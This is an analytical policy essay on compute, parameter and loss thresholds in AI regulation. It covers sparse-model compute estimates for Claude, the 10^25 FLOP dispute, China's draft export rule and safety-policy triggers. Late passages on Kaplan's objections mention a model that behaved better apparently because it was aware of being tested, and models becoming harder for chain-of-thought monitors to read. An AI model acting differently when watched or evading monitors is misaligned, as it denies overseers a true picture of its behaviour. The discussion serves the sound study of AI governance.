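A wrong sparsity ratio has little effect on the hardware estimate, because chips perform the same number of operations per second whatever share of the weights each token uses, except that sparse models often have lower utilization. But an outsider has to guess how many chips the run used and for how long. News reports and contracts may reveal how much hardware a company controls, but the company could use much of it for experiments or for serving customers.

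The parameter method depends on sparsity directly. Prices, speeds and tests of memorized facts tell an analyst more about a model's total size than about its active size, so the analyst has to divide the total by an assumed sparsity ratio. Li's knowledge test, for example, gives a central estimate of 3.5 trillion parameters for Claude Fable 5, with a range of about a factor of three either way. If Anthropic had trained a model of that size on 50 trillion tokens, an arbitrary but plausible amount, the result would be:

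| Assumed sparsity ratio | Active parameters | Training compute |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (dense) | 3.5 trillion | 1.1 × 10^27 |
| 8 | 440 billion | 1.3 × 10^26 |
| 30 | 117 billion | 3.5 × 10^25 |

The same total parameter count can therefore put a model far above the American threshold, slightly above it or well below it. The difference between the last two rows is disputed. A commenter on *My picture of the present in AI* asked why anyone should assume that leading closed models still have roughly GPT-4's ratio of total to active parameters, about 8 to 1, when Kimi K2 had reached about 30 to 1. A reasonable case for the lower ratio is that, for a fixed total, a model with more active parameters is usually better until the active share becomes quite large, and American labs can devote more computation to each token than Chinese ones. But this is an argument about incentives, and the ratios are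 known only for open models.

The error grows if the analyst also guesses the number of training tokens by assuming a fixed number per active parameter. Estimated compute is then proportional to the square of the active parameter count, so raising the sparsity ratio from 8 to 30 cuts the estimate by a factor of 14 instead of 3.75. Sparser models probably do best with more tokens per active parameter, which offsets part of this. If they need twice as many, the estimate falls by a factor of 7.

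Estimating a model's training compute from its benchmark scores does not require knowing its sparsity ratio, but this method overestimates the compute of efficiently trained models, as it did when Epoch AI applied it to DeepSeek-V2. Sparsity, better data or a better training method can each cause this error.

### Was a wrong sparsity ratio to blame?

No public source ties the overestimates of Claude's compute to sparsity. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* reports that Kaplan credits rapid algorithmic progress for the low compute figures. That progress could include sparser models, but it could equally mean better data, training settings or reinforcement learning. He and McCandlish did not say whose estimates had been wrong, or by how much.

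Nesov's revision is the most detailed public attempt to explain the error. He had guessed that Anthropic initially trained the Opus 4 models with 3 × 10^26 operations. After the disclosure, he changed almost everything except the sparsity ratio:

| Assumption | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Sparsity ratio | 8 | 8 |
| Active parameters | 650 billion | 450 billion |
| Tokens per active parameter | 120 | 60 |
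| Implied training tokens | 78 trillion | 27 trillion |
| Arithmetic | 8-bit | 16-bit |
| Hardware, in H100 chips | 50,000 | 25,000 |
| Implied training compute | 3.0 × 10^26 | 7.3 × 10^25 |

The parameter and hardware methods both give a roughly fourfold reduction in compute. The first halves the tokens per parameter and shrinks the model by about 30 per cent. The second halves the number of chips and switches from 8-bit to 16-bit arithmetic, which an H100 performs at half the speed. At 40 per cent utilization, the larger cluster would take 88 days to perform the computation in the original estimate, and the smaller one would perform 7.5 × 10^25 operations in the same time.

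A smaller model is also cheaper to run, so at Anthropic's prices it would earn a larger profit than Nesov had assumed. To keep the margin plausible, he lowered his estimate of chip utilisation when serving customers from 60 or 70 per cent to about 40 per cent. Each of these numbers is a guess, and other combinations would fit just as well. With the original 120 tokens per active parameter, a model with 320 billion active parameters would also take about 7.4 × 10^25 operations. If it had the 5.2 trillion total parameters that Nesov's first estimate implies, its sparsity ratio would be 16 instead of 8. A wrong sparsity ratio could therefore explain the overestimate, but so could a wrong guess about number formats or training data, and we can't tell which from Anthropic's statement.

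Distillation is another possible cause. If Anthropic trained some of its models on the outputs of larger ones, they could perform better than their own compute suggests. Nesov considers this possible for Opus 4.8. He also thinks that Anthropic and OpenAI keep training the same base models between releases. If so, an estimate for one version may not apply to the next. SB 53 would count the operations for those versions together, because its total includes later modifications to an earlier model.

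### What fits under 10^26

Whatever Anthropic did, a developer can build a very large sparse model without crossing the threshold. Consider one with 6 trillion total parameters, of which 200 billion are active, trained on 50 trillion tokens:

- the sparse model takes 6 × (2 × 10^11) × (5 × 10^13) = 6 × 10^25 FLOP
- a dense model with 6 trillion parameters takes 6 × (6 × 10^12) × (5 × 10^13) = 1.8 × 10^27 FLOP

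The dense model uses 30 times as much compute as the sparse one, a factor equal to the sparsity ratio. This puts the dense model at 18 times the threshold and the sparse one 40 per cent below it.

The developer would have 4 × 10^25 FLOP left for reinforcement learning. In this stage a model generates text and then learns from it, which takes about 2 FLOP per active parameter to generate each token and 6 to train on it. With 200 billion active parameters, that is enough for 25 trillion tokens, half as many as in pre-training.

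The dense model in this comparison is an unrealistic alternative. It would be trained on only about eight tokens per parameter, well below the 20 that the Chinchilla study recommended, and a smaller dense model could match the sparse model's performance. The geometric-mean rule puts the sparse model's dense equivalent at about 1.1 trillion parameters. Training that on the same text would take 3.3 × 10^26 FLOP, still over the threshold. More generally, the sparse model's effective compute exceeds 10^26 if its compute-equivalent gain over a dense model is greater than 1.67. Gundlach and colleagues' factor of 2 and the Ling team's 7.2 are both above that level, but Li and colleagues' 1.4, from models of equal total size, is below it.

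At 50 trillion tokens, ignoring later training, the largest models that fit under the American and European thresholds are:

| Sparsity ratio | Total parameters at 10^26 | Total parameters at 10^25 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (dense) | 333 billion | 33 billion |
| 8 | 2.7 trillion | 267 billion |
| 30 | 10 trillion | 1 trillion |

### The dispute over 10^25

Anthropic has argued since June 2026 that the compute threshold for large developers should be 10^25, 机器之心 reports. The disclosure supports the case for a lower threshold, because a law meant to cover frontier models may already miss some of them. If Nesov's revised figure for Opus is close, a threshold of 10^25 would cover those models by a wide margin.

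David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, criticized the proposal on 30 November. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports that he argued it would burden smaller companies and independent developers with rules meant for the most advanced systems. Large companies can absorb such costs more easily, so the rules could protect them from competition. The article compares the proposed 10^25 FLOP threshold with about 10^27 FLOP for leading models, a hundredfold difference.

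McCandlish's post four days later was not presented as a reply to Sacks, but it weakens Sacks's comparison. If most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations to train, they used less than ten times the proposed threshold. The hundredfold gap may hold for the largest training runs, but those are a poor guide to how much compute a capable model needs.

Sacks's point about costs doesn't depend on the size of that gap. On the same assumptions as before, 10^25 operations cost about $21 million, which a well-funded start-up could afford but a hobbyist couldn't. Without a revenue test, a start-up that trained one model above 10^25 could face the same paperwork as Anthropic. Adding one would answer much of this objection. California's $500 million revenue test already spares smaller companies the safety framework and the internal-risk summaries, and a federal law could exempt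 those companies altogether.

Sparsity makes the burden uneven. The dense Mistral Large 2 would exceed the lower threshold, but Kimi K2 would not, despite having eight times as many total parameters. Small developers of dense models would have the most reason to complain, though they could avoid the threshold by adopting the sparse designs many of their rivals already use.

A lower threshold would also become outdated. If the compute needed for a given level of performance falls threefold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimated for 2012 to 2023, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today will take 10^25 in about two years. At the sixfold rate from the newer benchmark study, the same drop will take about 15 months.

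backslashN argued that the disclosure is bad news for international agreements that would rely on monitoring large computing clusters, because smaller, unmonitored clusters could become dangerous sooner than the agreements' designers assumed. Nesov replied that this depends on how much compute the most dangerous capabilities need. He guesses that training Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 operations and that newer methods have cut the requirement by a factor of three, so reproducing it would still take about 10^26. If he is right, reproducing a mid-2026 frontier model takes about as much compute as the current American threshold, and another similar improvement would put such a model well below it.

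California has a procedure for reconsidering its threshold. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer. It has to consider whether companies can tell before training that they will be covered, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can verify the result. A count of operations is simple and lets companies know in advance whether they will be covered. *Training Compute Thresholds* supports compute as a first filter partly because outsiders can check it, but the public estimates of Claude's compute show how unreliable such checks are without access to the developer's or cloud provider's records. Effective compute would account for a sparse model's efficiency but would be even harder to verify, because an outsider would have to know both the number of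 operations and the efficiency gain. The department can only send its recommendations to the legislature. It can't change the threshold itself or designate a capable model that falls below it, as the European Commission can.

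## China's draft export rule with a two-trillion-parameter test

The European and American thresholds count the operations used in training. On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed an export rule that counts parameters as well. It would restrict the export of a large model's core technology if the model meets any one of three tests: its training took at least 10^26 operations, it has at least two trillion parameters, or its capabilities rank in the world's top ten. A sparse model with two trillion parameters can take far fewer than 10^26 operations to train, so the parameter test covers models that the compute test would miss.

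### What the draft restricts

China's Ministry of Commerce (商务部, 2026) and Ministry of Science and Technology issued Announcement No. 48, a draft that would add 40 technologies to the country's catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports. Of these, 23 concern AI and the rest concern medicine and solar power. The draft would prohibit 14 of the 40 and restrict the other 26, according to the Xinhua news agency report *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (谢 and 黄, 2026). A company can apply for a licence to export a restricted technology but not a prohibited one.

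The draft's three tests for large models are in an annex. 荣 (2026) summarizes them for the magazine South Reviews in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*. Other entries depend on training data, and would prohibit exports of models trained on China's "core data" and restrict exports of those trained on "important data", two categories of sensitive information in Chinese law. 玉渊谭天 (2026) points out in *中国AI禁令”是怎么回事*, a state-media commentary, that these entries apply to models of any size.

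荣 traces the proposal partly to Manus, an AI agent developed in China. The company behind it moved to Singapore in 2025 and agreed to sell itself to Meta for at least $2 billion, but Chinese regulators blocked the sale in April 2026. In 央视新闻's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), the ministry's spokesperson gave the broader reasons of keeping AI under control and preventing its misuse, for example to write malicious code.

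Much of the trade in Chinese models would be unaffected. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers the deployment of restricted models abroad but not access through an API, the connection by which a customer's software sends requests to a model on the developer's servers. The ministry's explanation, as 谢 and 黄 report it, gives this division:

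| How a restricted model reaches users abroad | Treatment |
|---|---|
| API, app, website or online software | not covered |
| Light version on the user's own device | not covered |
| Technology already public through open release or a paper | not covered |
| New open-source release | licence, nearly automatic |
| Deployment on the developer's own cloud abroad | licence, can be automatic |
| Other local deployment abroad | licence |

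The exemption therefore applies only after a model has been openly released. A developer about to publish a restricted model would still need a licence, though the ministry says it would grant one almost as soon as the developer applied. The exemption also covers only what the developer has published. Moonshot AI, for example, has released Kimi K3's weights but might still need a licence to sell unpublished training methods to a foreign company.

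The ministries took comments until 15 November. They also introduced a temporary requirement that applied immediately and lasts until the revised catalogue takes effect. Before exporting a listed technology, a company must register the recipient, destination, intended use and expected price. The requirement covers sales of technology, licences for its use abroad and deals that put its owner under foreign control, including deals already under way. By 23 October, 玉渊谭天 reports, DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and gone ahead with open releases and overseas licensing. Companies still hoped for clearer instructions on how to comply.

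### Total or active parameters

荣 describes the second test only as a parameter count of at least 2 trillion. The article implies that this means total parameters, because it places Kimi K3 above the threshold, and K3 has 2.8 trillion total parameters but only 104 billion active ones. 科技日报's *国产开源大模型参数规模冲击新高度* (2026) also used the total when it called K3 the largest open model in the world in July.

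If the test counted active parameters, it would have almost no effect. K3 would reach about a twentieth of the threshold, and even PaLM, Google's dense model with 540 billion parameters, would reach only about a quarter. A model with two trillion active parameters would pass 10^26 operations early in any reasonable training run, so the compute test would already cover it.

### When the two numerical tests disagree

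By the usual rule of 6 FLOP per active parameter per token, a model with two trillion total parameters reaches 10^26 FLOP after

10^26 × s ÷ (6 × 2 × 10^12) ≈ 8.3 trillion × s tokens

where s is its sparsity ratio.

| Sparsity ratio | Active parameters | Tokens needed to reach 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (dense) | 2 trillion | 8.3 trillion |
| 8 | 250 billion | 67 trillion |
| 27 (as in Kimi K3) | 74 billion | 225 trillion |
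| 33 | 60 billion | 278 trillion |

For the dense model, 8.3 trillion tokens is about four per parameter, a fifth of what the Chinchilla study recommended. A developer who followed that recommendation would pass 10^26 FLOP with a dense model of about 910 billion parameters, less than half the size in the parameter test, so in practice the parameter test adds nothing for dense models. For the sparsest model in the table, 278 trillion tokens is 18 times what Moonshot AI used for Kimi K2.

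Four invented models show the possible combinations:

| Model | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Meets the parameter test | Meets the compute test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, 2 trillion | 40 trillion | 4.8 × 10^26 | yes | yes |
| Sparse, 2 trillion total, 60 billion active | 30 trillion | 1.1 × 10^25 | yes | no |
| Dense, 500 billion | 40 trillion | 1.2 × 10^26 | no | yes |
| Sparse, 1.9 trillion total, 200 billion active | 50 trillion | 6.0 × 10^25 | no | no |

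The last model took more than five times as much compute as the second and is probably stronger, but it is the only one of the four that meets neither test.

### The tests applied to Chinese models

荣 names three Chinese models with more than two trillion parameters: Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion but ranks in the global top ten, so it meets the third test instead.

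Kimi K3's training compute almost certainly falls short of 10^26 FLOP. With 104 billion active parameters, the model would need about 160 trillion training tokens to reach that figure, ten times as many as K2 was trained on. Training it on 50 trillion tokens would take 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP, and later reinforcement learning would have to use more than twice that much compute to bring the total to 10^26.

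Total parameter counts alone are not enough to determine whether Qwen3.8-Max or ERNIE 5.0 reaches the compute threshold. If trained on 50 trillion tokens, either model would need at least 333 billion active parameters to reach it, more than three times as many as K3 has. That is possible, but would be a large departure from the sparse designs that Chinese developers have disclosed.

The draft would have little effect on most of these models. K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro are already public, and 荣 expects the same exemption to cover the open version of Qwen3.8-Max. ERNIE 5.0 is closed, so Baidu would need a licence to install it on a foreign customer's servers or to sell the underlying technology abroad, but it could keep selling access through an API.

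### The case for counting parameters

Anyone who has a model's weights can easily check its parameter count by adding up the sizes of the matrices, without trusting the developer's account of how it trained the model. File size alone is not quite enough, because two trillion parameters take up one terabyte at 4 bits each and four terabytes at 16 bits, but an inspector can also find the number format in the files. The number of training tokens can't be read from the files, so checking the compute test requires records from the developer or whoever owned the chips.

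This matters more for an export rule than for a safety law because the weights are often what a company wants to send abroad. A developer also knows the parameter count before training starts, while its compute estimate can change if it extends the run. The parameter count loses this advantage when a regulator judges a closed model from outside. If Li's knowledge test estimates that a model has two trillion parameters, the true count could be anywhere from about 700 billion to 6 trillion.

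Total parameters also partly reflect how hard a model is to engineer. For PanGu-Σ, Ren and colleagues estimate that training two trillion parameters with Adam takes more than 32 terabytes of memory. A developer has to spread the model over many chips and keep the experts evenly loaded. If the rule is meant to keep such know-how in China, total parameters are a more sensible measure than they would be in a rule about dangerous capabilities. They are still a rough measure, because a company can master the same methods on a model of one trillion parameters.

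The total parameter count is also a reasonable guide to how much knowledge a model has memorized, but it is a weaker guide to reasoning. A compute test understates memorized knowledge for sparse models.

### Weak models above the line and strong ones below it

A developer could meet the parameter test with very little compute. Training a model with two trillion total and 10 billion active parameters on five trillion tokens would take 3 × 10^23 FLOP, about as much as GPT-3. At the chip prices used earlier for the American threshold, this would cost roughly $630,000, or somewhat more if the chips run such a sparse model inefficiently. Even if sparsity brought a tenfold compute-equivalent gain, the model's effective compute would be less than the actual compute DeepSeek used to train V3 in 2024.

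Older models also show that parameter count is a poor guide to capability. BaGuaLu, at 174 trillion parameters, would be 87 times the limit. Google's Switch-C, from January 2021, scored below a smaller model from the same paper. It has about as many parameters as DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which is among the ten best models in the world five years later.

Staying just below two trillion would not be hard either. If Moonshot AI rebuilt K3 with 634 experts instead of 896 and changed nothing else, the total would fall from 2.8 trillion parameters to just under 2 trillion, while each token would still use 104 billion. By the Ling team's formula, the smaller model would need about 19 per cent more training compute at 10^25 FLOP to perform equally well. That estimate extrapolates far beyond the team's experiments, and K3's experts may not behave like theirs. But the increase would have to be many times larger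 to bring K3's training compute near 10^26 FLOP.

Developers have other ways to reduce the parameter count. A looped model, for example, gets more computation from fewer stored weights. A developer might also train a model above the threshold and remove the least useful experts before exporting it, but that would work only if officials count the parameters of the exported model rather than those of the model as trained.

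The two-trillion-parameter threshold may soon be outdated. Moonshot AI's models grew 2.8-fold in the year from K2 to K3, and at that pace two trillion parameters would soon be an ordinary size for a leading open model. 玉渊谭天 reports that officials began work on the draft in the first half of 2026 and kept adjusting some of the AI entries as the industry changed. The ministry has promised to remove technologies from the catalogue once they are no longer advanced, which could mean raising the threshold or dropping it.

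### What a place in the top ten adds

The third test covers strong models whatever their architecture. DeepSeek-V4-Pro qualifies at 1.6 trillion parameters, and it would still qualify if DeepSeek got the same performance from half as many. The test also doesn't need updating as models improve, because a model drops out when enough better ones appear.

The ranking criterion makes the rule less predictable for developers. They can calculate a model's parameters and compute in advance, but they can't know its rank until someone has tested it against other models, and a competitor's release can then change that rank. A company could apply for a licence for a top-ten model and find a month later that it no longer needs one.

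The result also depends on which leaderboard is used, and 荣's summary doesn't name one. Two models can change order from one test to the next, as Ling-mini-beta and its dense counterpart did. A leaderboard that lists several versions of one model separately would leave fewer places for other models. An unreleased model may have no public rank, even though unpublished technology is what the draft leaves subject to control.

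For AI agents, the draft uses fixed performance levels instead. One covers planning technology that can split a task into a chain of at least 20 steps, with at least 80 per cent accuracy in the splitting and 90 per cent success on the steps. A developer can measure this privately before release, and the result doesn't depend on what competitors do. But as ordinary agents improve, more of them will meet a fixed level, so officials would have to keep raising it.

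The draft would restrict any model that meets one of its three tests, so the ranking test would cover a strong model such as DeepSeek-V4-Pro that the parameter test misses. A two-trillion-parameter model trained with little compute would still be restricted, however low it ranked. Requiring a model to meet two tests would free that model, but it would also free DeepSeek-V4-Pro unless its training had taken 10^26 operations. Under the current draft, the developer of a large but weak model would have to rely on the ministry to grant a licence.

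## Company safety policies that measure effective compute or loss

In 2023 and 2024, before any of these legal thresholds took effect, three AI companies adopted voluntary policies that used effective compute to decide when to test a model for dangerous abilities. Effective compute includes gains from better methods, so a developer could not avoid a test just by switching to a sparse design that needs less arithmetic. All three have since dropped the numerical triggers. In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic began to argue over a different measure, pretraining loss.

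### Tests after a twofold, fourfold or sixfold rise

The first of these policies was version 1.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic, 2023). The company promised to pause training before a model's abilities outgrew the security measures in place. It would test for dangerous capabilities after every fourfold rise in effective compute, including during training runs, and every three months to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools. It designed the tests to give early warning, with a safety buffer of about sixfold, so that training could continue during testing.

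Anthropic defined effective compute as roughly the compute that training a model would have taken without improvements in pretraining or fine-tuning techniques. In practice, Anthropic would track a measure of capability, such as loss on a test set.

OpenAI set a lower trigger in its first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023. It said it would evaluate models "at every 2x effective compute increase during training runs", as quoted by the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*. In its Frontier Safety Framework of May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test models after every sixfold rise in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning progress.

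| Company | Original trigger | Later approach |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 4 times effective compute, or 3 months | risk reports every 3 to 6 months, plus extra analysis of much stronger models |
| OpenAI | 2 times effective compute | capability thresholds in tracked risk categories |
| Google DeepMind | 6 times effective compute, or 3 months of fine-tuning progress | regular early-warning tests with alert thresholds |

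OpenAI made the change in April 2025, in version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework*. When OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini under the new version, an internal advisory group judged whether either model had reached "High" capability in three risk categories. The Preparedness Framework does not depend on legal compute thresholds, which OpenAI addresses in a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*.

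Anthropic kept the fourfold step in version 2.0 of its policy in October 2024 but had dropped it by version 3.4, in effect since July 2026. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic publishes an extra risk analysis when it releases a model it judges "significantly more capable" than those it has already analysed, but the policy sets no numerical threshold for this.

Effective compute still appears in a footnote about automated research. One of the policy's thresholds is a doubling of the rate of AI progress that plausibly comes in large part from AI doing the research. The footnote's example is a normal year in which compute and algorithmic efficiency each grow threefold, for a ninefold "effective scaleup". Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one, which is an 81-fold scaleup. If a switch to sparse models multiplied a normal year's scaleup by 7, the total would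 be 63-fold, below the threshold. A larger gain could pass 81-fold, but it would not meet the requirement about AI's role in the research if human researchers had designed the new architecture.

### What a sparse model does to the trigger

Under Anthropic's original definition of effective compute, a company compares the new model's loss with a curve of loss against compute for its old method. The comparison doesn't directly use total or active parameter counts. If a sparse model is trained with the same compute as a model built with the old method, its effective compute is higher only by its compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times more compute the old method would need to reach the same loss.

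Suppose the last model a company tested was dense and took 10^25 FLOP. The next is sparse and takes the same amount.

| Assumed gain | Effective compute (FLOP) | Twofold trigger | Fourfold trigger | Sixfold trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 × 10^25 | reached | not reached | not reached |
| 7 | 7 × 10^25 | passed | passed | passed |

With a gain of 2, the company could switch to a sparse model and almost double its training compute before Anthropic's original policy required a test. With a constant gain of 7 throughout the run, the sparse model would reach the fourfold trigger after 5.7 × 10^24 FLOP, little more than half the compute used to train its dense predecessor. If the company tested the model only at the end of the run, the model would also have used up the sixfold safety buffer.

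Both gains are within the range researchers have published, so whether the trigger applied would depend on the company's own estimate. The three-month rule limited the damage from a low estimate, because a test would follow anyway.

The loss curve shows roughly how precise that estimate has to be. On Gundlach and colleagues' curve for transformers, a twofold rise in effective compute lowers the avoidable part of the loss by 6 per cent, a fourfold rise by 12 per cent and a sevenfold rise by 17 per cent. A 1 per cent error in the avoidable loss changes effective compute by about 11 per cent, which would matter only close to the trigger. The choice of reference method can matter more, because a threefold gain on the transformer curve becomes a 4.6-fold gain on their LSTM curve and passes the trigger.

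### Pachocki's proposal

A limit on loss needs no reference curve. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (22 November 2026) that AI developers use perplexity, or equivalently loss, to compare their models and set shared safety standards. He also published OpenAI's own measurements since GPT-3.5.

Pachocki wants developers to agree on "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements, and to promise not to cross a limit until they reach a stated milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. One possible milestone is a successor to today's monitors, which read a model's chain of thought (the text it writes while working out an answer). He expects new transformative capabilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70 but doesn't know what they will be, according to a passage quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*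 (Davidmanheim, 2026).

OpenAI may be close to that range. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures for the evaluator METR. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. 机器之心 reports that OpenAI's unreleased November model is at 0.732. At the faster rate, OpenAI would enter the range two and a half months after that model and reach the bottom of it after four months. The speed-up is somewhat uncertain. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects a measurement artefact and that OpenAI admits its test set is small, but Mowshowitz doubts that the trend is an artefact.

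Loss treats sparse and dense models alike because it depends only on their predictions. For a test text of n tokens,

loss = −(1 ÷ n) × the sum of log p over all tokens

where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. Ling-mini-beta and the dense model it was tested against ended within about 0.01 of each other, so a limit on loss would treat them almost identically. A limit on total parameters would treat the sparse model as nearly three times as large, and a limit on compute would treat it as about a seventh of the size.

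The formula also has a weakness unrelated to sparsity, because it averages over tokens and companies split text into tokens differently. If one company's tokenizer produces 1.3 times as many tokens from the same text, an equally good model's loss falls from 0.76 to 0.58. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses more tokens per word than OpenAI, so its models would appear closer to a fixed limit. OpenAI researchers replied that this is easy to adjust for. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens would correct for the difference. But the companies also test on different text. Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that, as a result, only the shapes of the two companies' curves can be compared.

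### Kaplan's three objections

Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December with Anthropic's own loss curve. He calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit.

The first is that loss does not register what a model gains from reinforcement learning. Kaplan's evidence, as 机器之心 reports it, compares loss with Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score:

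| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the stronger o3. Similarly, three successive versions of Claude Sonnet, from 3.5 to 3.7, all had a loss of 0.279 while their index rose from 130 to 140.5. Mowshowitz makes the same point about OpenAI's curve, where GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 are close together despite being almost three years apart. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, had already criticized frontier AI laws for assuming that larger pretraining runs are the path to more advanced capabilities, and a limit on loss depends on the same assumption.

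The second drawback is that developers could easily make their loss look worse. They could change how the learning rate falls at the end of pretraining, add other training objectives, or let the format of the test data drift away from that of the training data. These changes wouldn't necessarily weaken the finished product, and customers don't pay for low loss. To lower a model's score on a capability index, a developer would have to sell a worse product or lie about it, and an auditor would be more likely to catch the lie. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, also thought that perplexity would be easy to manipulate. Davidmanheim replied that most other plausible measures would be even easier to manipulate, but agreed that a limit on pretraining alone is not enough.

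Kaplan's third objection is that a limit would push developers towards smaller base models with much heavier reinforcement learning, which he considers more dangerous. Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement-learning environments, and intense optimization can magnify a mistake in any of them. As evidence, he cites automated alignment audits of four models that went through the same post-training. The smallest, Haiku 5.5, had a misalignment score of 3.19, and the largest, Fable 5.2, had a score of 2.67 (lower is better).

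This evidence is weak, as he acknowledges. Fable 5.2 was also the model most aware of being tested, which may be why it behaved better. On the other side, OpenAI found that models can do more without a visible chain of thought as loss falls, which makes them harder to monitor. Kaplan answers that the monitoring models can improve along with the monitored models.

Sparse models reduce the computation needed for reinforcement learning. At equal loss, Ling-mini-beta uses about a seventh of the dense model's computation per token, so the same number of operations would allow about seven times as much reinforcement learning, though the saving in chip time would be smaller. A limit on loss would still apply equally to both base models, and it would not account for any differences in reasoning between sparse and dense models with the same loss.

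### Capability indices and delays

Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add measurements of the finished model: a capability index, tests of whether it can evade monitoring, how much AI speeds up AI research, and how involved humans remain.

The method behind the index comes from Ho and colleagues' benchmark study. It fits

score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty))

where σ is an S-shaped curve between 0 and 100 per cent. Each benchmark has its own slope and difficulty, each model has one capability value, and a model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50 per cent. The formula contains no compute or parameter counts, so a sparse model gets no special treatment, and unlike loss the index also reflects reinforcement learning. But one number can hide an uneven profile. The study found that Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse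 on one that uses images. A sparse model that is strong on knowledge and weak on some kinds of reasoning could likewise have an unremarkable index.

A developer also has to wait longer to measure the index than to measure loss, because it must first train the model to use its abilities. In Anthropic's data, neither measure is a reliable substitute for the other. From Fable 5 to Fable 5.1, loss fell by 0.002 and the index rose by 4.7 points. From Fable 5.2 to the November internal model, loss fell six times as much, by 0.012, but the index rose by only 6.9 points.

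Delays almost entirely avoid the need to choose a measure. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November that the company would postpone pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks. Kaplan also supports a waiting period of some days before a company uses a new internal model for AI research. Stein-Perlman prefers caps on compute, with deployment delays as his second choice, because he thinks algorithmic progress would accumulate while a limit on individual models was in place.

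### Who can check the numbers

| Measure | What an outside checker needs |
|---|---|
| Training operations | records of chips, running time and utilization |
| Effective compute | those records, plus a series of training runs with the reference method |
| Pretraining loss | the model before reinforcement learning, and text it has never seen |
| Capability index | access to the finished model, and a set of benchmarks |

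A regulator can audit operations from the records of the developer or its cloud provider without seeing the model. Effective compute is the hardest of the four to check. The reference runs use the company's own data and training methods, so a regulator would need a large cluster and the company's trade secrets to repeat them. If it accepted the company's curve instead, it would be relying on the company for the number it was trying to check.

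To measure loss, a regulator could keep a test text secret and have an evaluator run each company's base model on it. OpenAI's current test set comes from its own codebase and can't serve this purpose because outsiders can't see it. Even a perfect measurement would miss some kinds of manipulation. If a company deliberately ended pretraining with a poor learning-rate schedule, the evaluator would measure the higher loss correctly but underestimate how much further training could improve the model.

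Anyone can run benchmarks on a released model, but a pacing agreement would have to cover unreleased models too. Results also depend on the test settings. Anthropic tested Claude in its best internal configuration and OpenAI's models in their public configurations, so its comparison of the two companies is not quite even.

Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit embedded evaluators, outsiders with access similar to employees'. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says that they will monitor, among other things, how the company divides its compute between uses. This access would make it much easier for the evaluators to check the company's claims, but would help the public less. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could state their main conclusions about risk,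 but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Anthropic's current policy also forbids external reviewers of its risk reports from disclosing confidential details such as a model's architecture, cost or size, so a reviewer who learned a Claude model's sparsity ratio could not publish it.
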